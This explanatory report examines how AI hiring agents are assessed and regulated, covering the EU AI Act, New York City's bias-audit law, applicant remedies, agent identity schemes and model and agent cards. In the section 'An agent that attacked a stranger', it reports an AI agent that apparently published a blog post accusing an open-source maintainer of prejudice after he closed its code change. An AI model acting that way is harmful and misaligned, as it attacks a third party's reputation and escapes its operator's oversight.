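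Their hiring example is a model that predicts whether an employee will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low scorers automatically. This assumes that the forecast is accurate, that a low score reflects poor diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. People also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so even a very accurate forecast would not measure diligence.

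Suppose the vendor adds such a score to its hiring agent. Its validity case would start by **specifying the claim**, including the jobs and people it covers, the period and the decision it supports. "Applicants who score below 30 are less likely to stay a year in a warehouse job" could be a usable claim once the vendor says whether dismissals count as leaving. Saying that these applicants "are unreliable" is a character judgment and could not be a usable claim. Mukundan and colleagues would have the assessor require the vendor to withdraw that judgment, including from managers' guidance and the recorded reasons for rejections.

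The regulator would then ask **whether the evidence applies here**. Employers know how long people stay only if they hire them. Suppose 400 applicants scored below 30, the employer hired 20 of them, and 8 stayed for a year. The rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 380 would have stayed, to 97%, if all of them would have. The 20 were probably not typical of the group, because recruiters must have seen something in them that outweighed the score.

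More records of the same kind would not settle the question. Mukundan and colleagues show that observations cannot establish which of several explanations is true when all of them fit equally well. They suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified under every explanation that remains credible. Automatic rejection would not be justified unless the employer can rule out the higher rates, which it could do by hiring some low scorers at random and seeing how long they stay.

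Next, the regulator would compare the agent's benefits and harms with those of practical alternatives, such as the current recruiters or a short work test, which would also need validating. A benefit counts only as far as the evidence supports it. The employer can claim the hours it saves even if the score is not valid, but it can claim better hires only if it has shown that selecting by score produces them.

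Any approval should limit how employers may rely on the agent. For instance, it might let them use the score to decide which warehouse applications a recruiter reads first, but not to reject anyone. The software should enforce this limit, because a restriction that appears only in technical documents may have little effect on what staff do. The case must also specify what would end the approval, such as a new model or a different group of applicants, who can suspend the agent, and how the employer will reconsider past decisions.

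The assessment can end in four ways:

| Finding | What the regulator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Requires the vendor to reformulate or withdraw it | The score measures "diligence" |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Asks for more evidence, narrows the use or withholds permission | Rejecting low scorers improves hiring |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allows only that use, with monitoring | The agent checks English-language CVs for a forklift licence |
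| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspends the use and has past decisions reconsidered | The file reader has been dropping the second page |

Nobody has yet shown that the method works. Mukundan and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether assessors reach consistent conclusions and whether affected people get effective remedies. They base the duty to justify such conclusions on a 2017 privacy judgment by India's Supreme Court, but extending it to AI is their own proposal. They allow employers to share a vendor's evidence, but each employer must still justify its own use, so 500 employers could give the regulator 500 different arguments, which may be hard to compare.

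### Who receives which document under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on standard documents. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and lists many of them in Annex III. Recruitment is one, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. The Act calls the company that sells the system under its own name the *provider*, here the hiring vendor.

| Recipient | What it receives | From whom |
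|---|---|---|
| Authorities | A technical file on the system's design, testing and monitoring | The vendor |
| Deployer (the employer) | Instructions covering the intended use, accuracy, known risks and human oversight | The vendor |
| Company building on a general-purpose model (the vendor) | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | The model's developer |
| Public | An entry in an EU database, including the instructions for use | The vendor |
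| Affected person (the applicant) | Notice that the employer is using a high-risk system and, after an adverse decision with significant effects, an explanation on request | The employer |

The employer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent with the authority to overrule it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The recruiter gets no separate document, although the vendor's safety case depends on recruiters reversing four out of five wrong discards. Employers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

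The explanation an applicant receives must cover the agent's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it need not include an error rate. The applicant might find one in the instructions in the public database if they know which product the employer used.

The technical file has to show that the system complies and give authorities enough information to assess whether it does. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without naming a figure. Two vendors could both report 98% accuracy while defining a qualified applicant differently, and the regulator would have to reconcile the definitions before comparing the figures.

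Tests for discrimination may need data on ethnicity or disability, which EU law restricts. The EU amendments let vendors and employers use such data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Vendors and employers must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outsider may therefore see the results but be unable to recalculate them. National equality bodies can obtain the documents they need through the authority that supervises the product.

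Some vendors will argue that their product is not high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. An agent that only schedules interviews might qualify. The vendor has to record its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Since July, the public entry no longer has to summarize the grounds for the exemption, so an applicant can see that the vendor claimed one but may not be able to judge whether the claim was justified.

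### When a company may assess itself

A vendor of a hiring agent can carry out its own conformity assessment. It checks the agent and its own quality management against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the product on the market. The authority does not have to approve the agent first and might not read the technical file until something goes wrong.

According to the European Union amendments, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that outside bodies assess. A company can choose to assess its own biometric system instead if it fully applies suitable harmonized standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for that product, which may involve an outside body.

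Self-assessment is cheaper and spares authorities from examining every product before sale, but it lets the seller decide which evidence to collect and whether it is good enough. Mukundan and colleagues recommend independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution's incentives could undermine a credible review. A hiring agent that sends rejections on its own probably meets all three conditions, yet the EU leaves the vendor to assess it.

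The authority's power to investigate later partly makes up for this. If the hiring vendor buys its model from another company, a national authority supervises the agent. If the model's developer sells the agent itself, the EU's AI Office generally supervises the developer, while national authorities supervise the employers. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, make a company keep its data and appoint outside experts. Before finding a company in breach, it must show the company its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The evidence must therefore be strong enough to survive the company's challenge.

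Vendors can also involve a regulator earlier. By 2 August 2027, every EU country must run at least one *regulatory sandbox*, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Vendors may also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, with safeguards. Such a trial could show the regulator how recruiters use the agent, which the vendor can only predict in a technical file.

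### Dates and standards after the 2026 amendments

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and other Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

Some duties already apply. The European Commission lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Act's transparency requirements and for its enforcement. One requirement is that people must be able to tell when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A hiring agent that emails applicants in the EU therefore already has to make clear that it is an AI, more than a year before its vendor has to complete a technical file.

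The Act states its requirements in general terms, and a *harmonized standard* gives a company a detailed way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after publication and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*.

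*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced the first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. The standard became applicable as a harmonized standard on 14 October 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a company organizes its work, so following it does not show that an agent keeps its wrongful rejections below 2%.

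Standards closer to the agent are less advanced. The draft in CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists a draft on logging for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for hiring agents begin. The Commission would still have to review it. According to an undated factsheet on Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité, the responsible committee had published 18 standards and had 35 in development.

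The duties will begin even if the standards are late. The Commission had proposed starting them only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament and the Council of member governments rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies therefore know their deadlines but do not yet have full details of how to comply.

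To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well. They will deal with any comments in the next version, so an objection from a workers' group, for example, might change nothing until companies have already built their compliance around the first version. A complainant had already asked the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee, according to the European Ombudsman.

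### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. They apply to the companies that develop these models, so a hiring vendor that buys its model elsewhere would normally have no obligations under either law.

Both laws, as signed, require some disclosures to the public and others to the state. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death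 or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but they must report an incident to the state within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred. A faster report lets the state act sooner, though the developer may know less about the cause. New York also sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

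An employment regulator would learn little from these disclosures. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't show how the model treats career changers. The hiring vendor could use the published reports when choosing a model, but it may never see an incident report about the model its agent depends on.

### Rules for products, applied to agents

The EU's approach comes from product safety law, where a manufacturer assesses a design and then sells many copies of it, but an agent can change every week. Under the EU amendments, a hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new model, an extra tool or rewritten instructions would count, though any of them could change which applicants the agent rejects.

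The exemption could even discourage a vendor from repairing its agent, if the repair might trigger the full set of duties. Competition will probably limit this, since few customers in 2030 will want a hiring agent that still runs on a 2027 model. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendments do mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that define which systems an outside body is qualified to assess. It appears under emerging technologies that no other code covers. The code has no effect on a hiring agent that its vendor is allowed to assess without an outside body.

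A second difficulty is that agents often combine parts from several suppliers. If an employer connects a general office agent to a CV reader and has it screen applicants, the employer has put an ordinary system to a high-risk use. It therefore legally becomes the provider and needs its own technical file.

The amended Act requires the original seller to help with this by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The seller is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores that statement takes on a provider's duties without the evidence it needs to fulfil them.

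A vendor that builds a high-risk agent must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of open general-purpose models are not. Even complete information about each part may not reveal how the parts fail together. Suppliers may accurately tell the vendor that the CV reader reads only two pages and how well the model judges complete CVs, but the vendor still has to test the assembled agent to find out that it rejects people whose licence is on page three.

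### Companies unsure what would count

Many companies don't know what evidence a given provision requires. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, half from industry and half from universities, and then surveyed 15 professionals online. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own network, and most were based in Germany. The survey, which ended in March 2026, had 58 questions on topics such as preparation for the AI Act, the effort involved and possible AI tools for compliance.

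Of the 15 respondents, 14 considered the Act at least rather important for their organization or projects, but only one said their organization had fully implemented and was monitoring its internal requirements. Six were experimenting with measures or adapting their processes, and four were systematically following developments. Seven spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their legal obligations, and none of the 15 collected evidence automatically.

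Respondents were unsure how to interpret the Act's provisions in their own projects and lacked systematic ways to test for compliance. They also lacked data. Nine named cost and effort as an obstacle, seven named poor labels, and seven named too little data on subgroups. Some organizations have plenty of operational data but cannot easily reuse it because of limits set by customer consent, contracts or data protection rules. A hiring vendor, for example, could have millions of real applications but still test its agent on invented ones.

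With only 15 people, each answer moves a result by almost 7 percentage points, so these figures cannot show how common the problems are across Europe. Lai and colleagues also say their sample leaned towards organizations already interested in the Act, so others may be less prepared. Official guidance has also been slow. The law firm Arendt notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but it was still consulting on drafts until July.

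Software can help companies find gaps in their documents. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five laws and policies, including the AI Act. The comparison takes less than two minutes and costs about $3. The tool's ratings of possible violations correlated moderately with experts' ratings (0.63). But it assesses only the description, so if the hiring vendor wrote that recruiters reverse four out of five wrong discards, the tool could not check whether they do.

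## Evidence owed to people affected by an agent

A regulator makes decisions about AI hiring agents in general, but a rejected applicant wants to know what happened to their own application. The vendor can hold back a release, the employer can cancel the contract, the recruiter can overrule a shortlist and the regulator can withdraw permission, but an applicant can usually refuse the agent only by giving up their chance at the job. Applicants can't test the agent, and if it searches a database and passes them over, they may never learn that it exists.

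### What an applicant needs

The applicant first needs **notice** that an agent took part, because otherwise they have no reason to ask about it. Next they need to know **who is responsible for it**, so that they can send questions or complaints to someone who has to respond. They also need **error rates for people like them**, such as how often the agent rejects qualified people who trained abroad. The tester can measure these only with enough cases from that group. After a rejection, they need **reasons** specific enough to check, such as "no forklift licence found" rather than "not a strong match", so that they can point to the licence on page three if the agent missed it. Finally, they need **a way to contest the decision** with someone who can reverse it, preferably while the job is still open.

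Reasons are easier to contest if the agent keeps records for each applicant. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying what agents claim, argues that an applicant or auditor needs evidence of what the system claimed about the applicant and which source it used. In the example of the missing licence, that evidence would be the agent's finding and the pages of the CV it had read.

Error rates are mainly evidence for relying on the agent, because they help the applicant judge whether it is likely to treat them correctly. The applicant also needs a responsible person's name and a way to contest the decision, so that they can hold someone to account. They need these even if the agent is excellent, because a low error rate doesn't undo a wrong rejection. Notice and reasons help with both reliance and accountability. For example, notice can help someone decide whether to apply, if it comes beforehand,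 or whether to complain, if it comes afterwards.

### Whether "reliance" is the right word

An applicant who accepts an agent's rejection without checking it is relying on the agent, in the sense defined at the start. So is someone who turns down another interview because the agent has offered them one. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires checks on automated hiring tools, partly treats applicants as people with choices to make. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the published results are meant to let job seekers make informed choices, including not applying.

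But relying on something normally implies having an alternative. Someone who needs work may be unable to avoid every employer with a poor result. They also can't compare the tool with the human recruiters who would replace it, because no law requires employers to disclose those recruiters' bias, as Wright and colleagues point out. And if rejected applicants count as relying on the agent, an employer can mistake their silence for acceptance.

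The word "rely" fits an applicant who knows about the agent and has a real choice, such as asking for a person to review the file, but not someone whose file the agent discarded without their knowledge. Published averages may help the first applicant decide, but the second needs a record of their own case and somebody with a duty to respond.

### What Local Law 144 covers

New York City enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a *bias audit* of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

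The law covers screening as well as final hiring decisions, but only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer may therefore need an audit when another employer using the same hiring agent does not.

The law doesn't cover part of the agent's job. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says the requirements don't apply when a tool scans a bank of CVs or contacts people who have not applied. People the agent passes over at that stage get no notice and aren't included in any audit.

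### The impact ratio in numbers

The main figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the most selected group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is:

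43.6% / 51.7% = 0.84

Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum and requires no action if the ratio is low, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, so members of the smallest groups may find no ratio for their group.

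A selection rate is also different from an error rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each are qualified. The agent selects 40 men, all qualified, and 40 women, only 20 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1.0, yet the agent has rejected 20% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women. A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the agent made errors, since fewer members of one group may have a licence that the job really requires. Selection rates are easier to calculate because nobody has to judge who was qualified, but an applicant who wants to know how often the agent is wrong needs that judgment.

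For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, even if men have all of the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 20 people. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits.

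Missing data can matter even more. The tool in the city's example also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such gaps could change a result by assuming that everyone with missing data belongs to one group and that the tool selected either none or all of them. In the city's example, the selection rate for Black applicants could then be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, and their impact ratio from 0.51 to 1.27.

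Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes all the missing people belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the applicants whose details were known, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors can't fill the gaps by guessing people's race or sex, because the city doesn't allow inferred data.

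### Looking for the published audits

In the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might have kept an audit private to avoid legal risk. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". An applicant who finds no audit on a careers page also cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

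Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in this early collection were above 0.8, but that may partly reflect which employers chose to publish.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. A team of six spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and extracting the data. They struggled to identify the jobs involved in 62% of the audits. They often couldn't tell how much data came from the employer that posted the report, because the law lets employers pool their records. Some auditors tested tools on randomly generated scores. *From Transparency to Accountability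 and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules largely let auditors decide which evidence to use and how to interpret it.

An applicant is therefore unlikely to learn from these reports how an employer's tool treats people like them. The reports are more useful to researchers and regulators, though they too need to know what data an audit left out.

### The state's review and enforcement since

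The New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, where the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems.

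Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even a caller who reaches the right department may struggle, because the department's guidance says that a complaint should include the tool's name and type, and an applicant who got no notice is unlikely to know either.

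The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because most test complaints were misrouted and a missing audit does not show whether a violation occurred.

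Timko and Schmidt describe earlier enforcement actions as rare, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none in 2025, but enforcement now seems likely to become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

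Stricter enforcement should lead to more audits and notices online. It won't give applicants error rates, reasons or a human review, because Local Law 144 requires none of these. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but under the city's rule, employers don't have to provide one.

### Remedies and the right to sue

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handles complaints about missing audits and notices, while claims of discrimination go to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for having an audit done, but a vendor may still be liable under discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in 2024 allowed the plaintiff to proceed with a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at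 the Speed of AI*).

Wright and colleagues point out that Local Law 144 doesn't let job seekers sue over a missing audit or notice. A right to sue would make applicants less dependent on the department's priorities, but businesses object to such rights. The US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes a package of AI bills before the city council, argues that adding private lawsuits to penalties and other enforcement would create substantial litigation risk, and that standards should be clear before enforcement begins (Tomkowitz, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, 2026).

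The demand for clear standards has some merit for bias audits, because the city hasn't defined how much data an audit needs to be "statistically significant". It has less merit for notices, since a court can determine whether an employer gave one. A city could therefore let applicants sue over missing notices and leave disputes about statistics to the regulator.

### An agent that attacked a stranger

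Agents can also harm people who, unlike job applicants, have had no dealings with whoever runs them. Willison (2026) describes one case in *12th February 2026*. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that he later learned the account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw. The agent's operator eventually came forward, but anonymously, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The operator's usual instructions were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could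 see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub. An operator's logs could help settle the question, but nobody could make an unidentified operator hand them over.

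Shambaugh never relied on the agent, so its average error rate would have helped him little. He could tell that he was dealing with an AI, but he needed to know who ran it and how to get the post attacking him removed. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a record.

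According to The Shamblog, a news report about the case spread the harm further by including quotations that AI had made up. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case lists Shambaugh's posts and press coverage. Someone without a blog or an audience might have suffered the same attack and left no public record of it.

### Checking who sent an agent

Disclosing that a message comes from an AI doesn't show whose AI it is, and most agents in the AI Agent Index don't disclose by default that they are AI. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) proposes three requirements for agents that buy things: a verifiable identity, limits set by the person they act for, and a way for that person to withdraw permission. Andrew Shikiar, who wrote it, heads the FIDO Alliance, which promotes such standards.

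The person or organization behind the agent could sign a digital credential that names the agent, lists what it may do and says when the permission expires. The agent would present the credential to a website, which would check that the signature is valid, the requested action is permitted and the credential has not been withdrawn. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are early schemes of this kind for payments.

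The same method could protect job applicants. If an agent offers an interview and asks for a passport scan, the applicant's email service could use the agent's credential to check that the employer sent the agent and allowed it to request identity documents. A valid credential would not show that the agent screens applicants fairly.

It also might not show who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is responsible for it or whether that person validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that links each agent to one or more identified people or organizations, and suggest that organizations admit only registered agents.

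Registration would help most with operators who are willing to register, and an operator who wants to harass someone has a strong reason not to. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. A bank could turn away unregistered agents, but a volunteer software project that accepts work from strangers would first have to work out whether a contributor is an agent or a person. A public register would also expose the names of hobbyists who run harmless agents. The register could keep names private and release them after a credible complaint, but someone would have to decide which complaints are credible.

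### Letting affected people choose what to test

Public comments changed what New York's audits measure. After a second round of comments on the draft rule, the department required auditors to report how many people they had left out because their sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues needed that number to calculate how far missing data could change the results.

Industry lobbying also shaped the definition of a hiring tool and contributed to the law's lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age, according to research by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues cite. The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists a roundtable for civil and worker rights advocates held in May 2023, the month after the department announced the final rule. Advocacy organizations had commented on both drafts, but the roundtable came too late to change the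 rule.

New York City will also study how algorithmic tools affect its own staff, under the City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). The study must cover hiring and any feedback from employees about tools they use at work. The law doesn't specifically require feedback from people the city rejected, who are more likely than employees to know of wrongful rejections.

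A closer precedent comes from public housing rather than AI. The NYC Comptroller's *Annual Audit Report FY2023* describes how a committee of residents voted on two new audits for the city's auditors to carry out. A hiring vendor could similarly ask a panel of past applicants which failures to test for. They might choose mishandled career gaps or foreign qualifications, or application forms that don't work with a screen reader.

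One objection is cost. Paying a panel of 12 people $30 an hour for a four-hour meeting costs $1,440, but the tests they request may cost far more because each group needs its own trials. The vendor can spread that cost over its customers and ask the panel to rank its requests.

Another problem is that 12 volunteers can't represent all applicants, and those with time or a grievance are the most likely to come. This would be a serious flaw if the panel were estimating how often the agent fails, but one person's experience is enough to suggest a test. An employer can also invite applicants at random from its own records, including those it rejected, though this leaves out people the agent never contacted.

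Applicants can contribute to a test even if, as critics may also say, they lack the expertise to design one. The housing committee chose the subjects and left the work to auditors. People without specialist training can also find problems that experts overlook. The students who worked with Wright and colleagues showed how hard the notices were to find, which an expert checking only an audit's calculations would have missed.

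A company could still consult a panel and ignore it. If the company published the panel's requests and its reasons for refusing any of them, applicants and regulators could at least see which tests it had chosen not to run.

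## Writing documentation that several parties can use

A regulator examining the hiring agent needs the vendor's test cases, while a rejected applicant needs to know whom to write to. The vendor could write a separate document for each party, but after a few updates the documents may no longer agree. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. It concluded that a single document may not serve any group well, while several documents can leave readers unsure which ones exist and which to trust.

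### From model cards to policy cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* in 2019. A model card is a short, structured document about a trained model, with sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". According to *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), the readers of a model card are often developers who want to build the model into their own products.

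System cards extend this to the product around the model, including its filters and other safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies write these cards for different readers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of safety testing, which mainly suit specialists. Meta has published 22 cards that aim to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see.

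*Agent cards* add information about what an agent can access and do without approval. The AI Agent Index contains a card for each of 30 products. Outside researchers wrote these cards for other researchers and policymakers. *AGENT-O* (2026) proposes a similar format for healthcare agents, because a report on a model's performance can leave out how the agent works and who governs it.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing the rules for one deployed agent in a file, called a policy card, that both people and software can use. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. The employer's card might allow the hiring agent to book interviews, deny it access to medical records and require escalation before a rejection. Any exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. A program can check that the card is complete but not that the agent obeys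 it, so separate software still has to enforce the important rules.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index shows how little of this information developers publish about their agents. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30 that were highly autonomous, publicly available and either widely searched for or made by a major company. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, on subjects from legal terms to safety testing.

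The researchers used only public information, such as product documentation, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents. Each of the seven researchers covered the same set of fields across all 30 agents, which helped keep the entries consistent. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on four agents.

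Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with 17% of all entries. The share was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Some developers had published tests only of the underlying model, without the agent's tools and permissions. For 23 of the 30 agents in the index, the researchers found no information about external testing.

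The finding that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI is based on 21 agents for which the researchers found no documented default. Some of these agents may identify themselves as AI in practice. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so an employer that buys a hiring agent should check whether it has to turn disclosure on.

The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". That fairly describes what companies publish, but the Index can't show how much they test. Its entries use "None found" when there is no public information and "None" when absence is confirmed. A vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them only to customers. An employer can ask for those results before signing a contract,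 but an applicant usually can't, so an unpublished test is no more useful to the applicant than no test.

The entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025, and developers may have published more since. The AI Agent Index (2025) was still the latest edition on its website in June 2026, and there appears to be no newer one.

### Common ground or advertising

Puhlfürß and colleagues call cards *boundary objects*, meaning things that groups with different knowledge can use to work together. Winecoff and Bogen found some support for this inside companies, where people often skim the documentation and then arrange a meeting to ask about the rest. Even an incomplete card can start that conversation. But asking about gaps is much harder when the model comes from another company, and an applicant may have nobody to ask.

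Critics see developers' documentation as marketing. Staufer and colleagues describe a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish general safety frameworks but only selected evidence. Nine of the 30 agents they studied had published capability benchmark results, but many of those nine had no published safety evaluation.

Studies of the cards themselves also find uneven detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, along with documents from five leading developers. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered architecture and performance measures, and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The results depend on which cards researchers choose, since Winecoff and Bogen cite a finding that fewer than 30% of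 model cards contain evaluation results.

Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten model cards with 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from published guidelines. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised. All ten explained the quality of the model's data, training or results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, which a customer who relies on an agent for years needs to know.

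Some cards are poor even though nobody meant to hide anything. Winecoff and Bogen report that documentation rarely helps anyone get promoted and often benefits people other than those who write it. Under time pressure, writers copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank.

Scoring the cards could pressure developers to improve them. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on how fully public documents covered each of a list of topics. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. This method can find gaps, but it measures coverage, not truth, so a developer could raise its score by describing a badly designed test in detail.

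A complete and truthful card may still be useless to a lay reader. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which non-technical practitioners used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly identify what the model was for.

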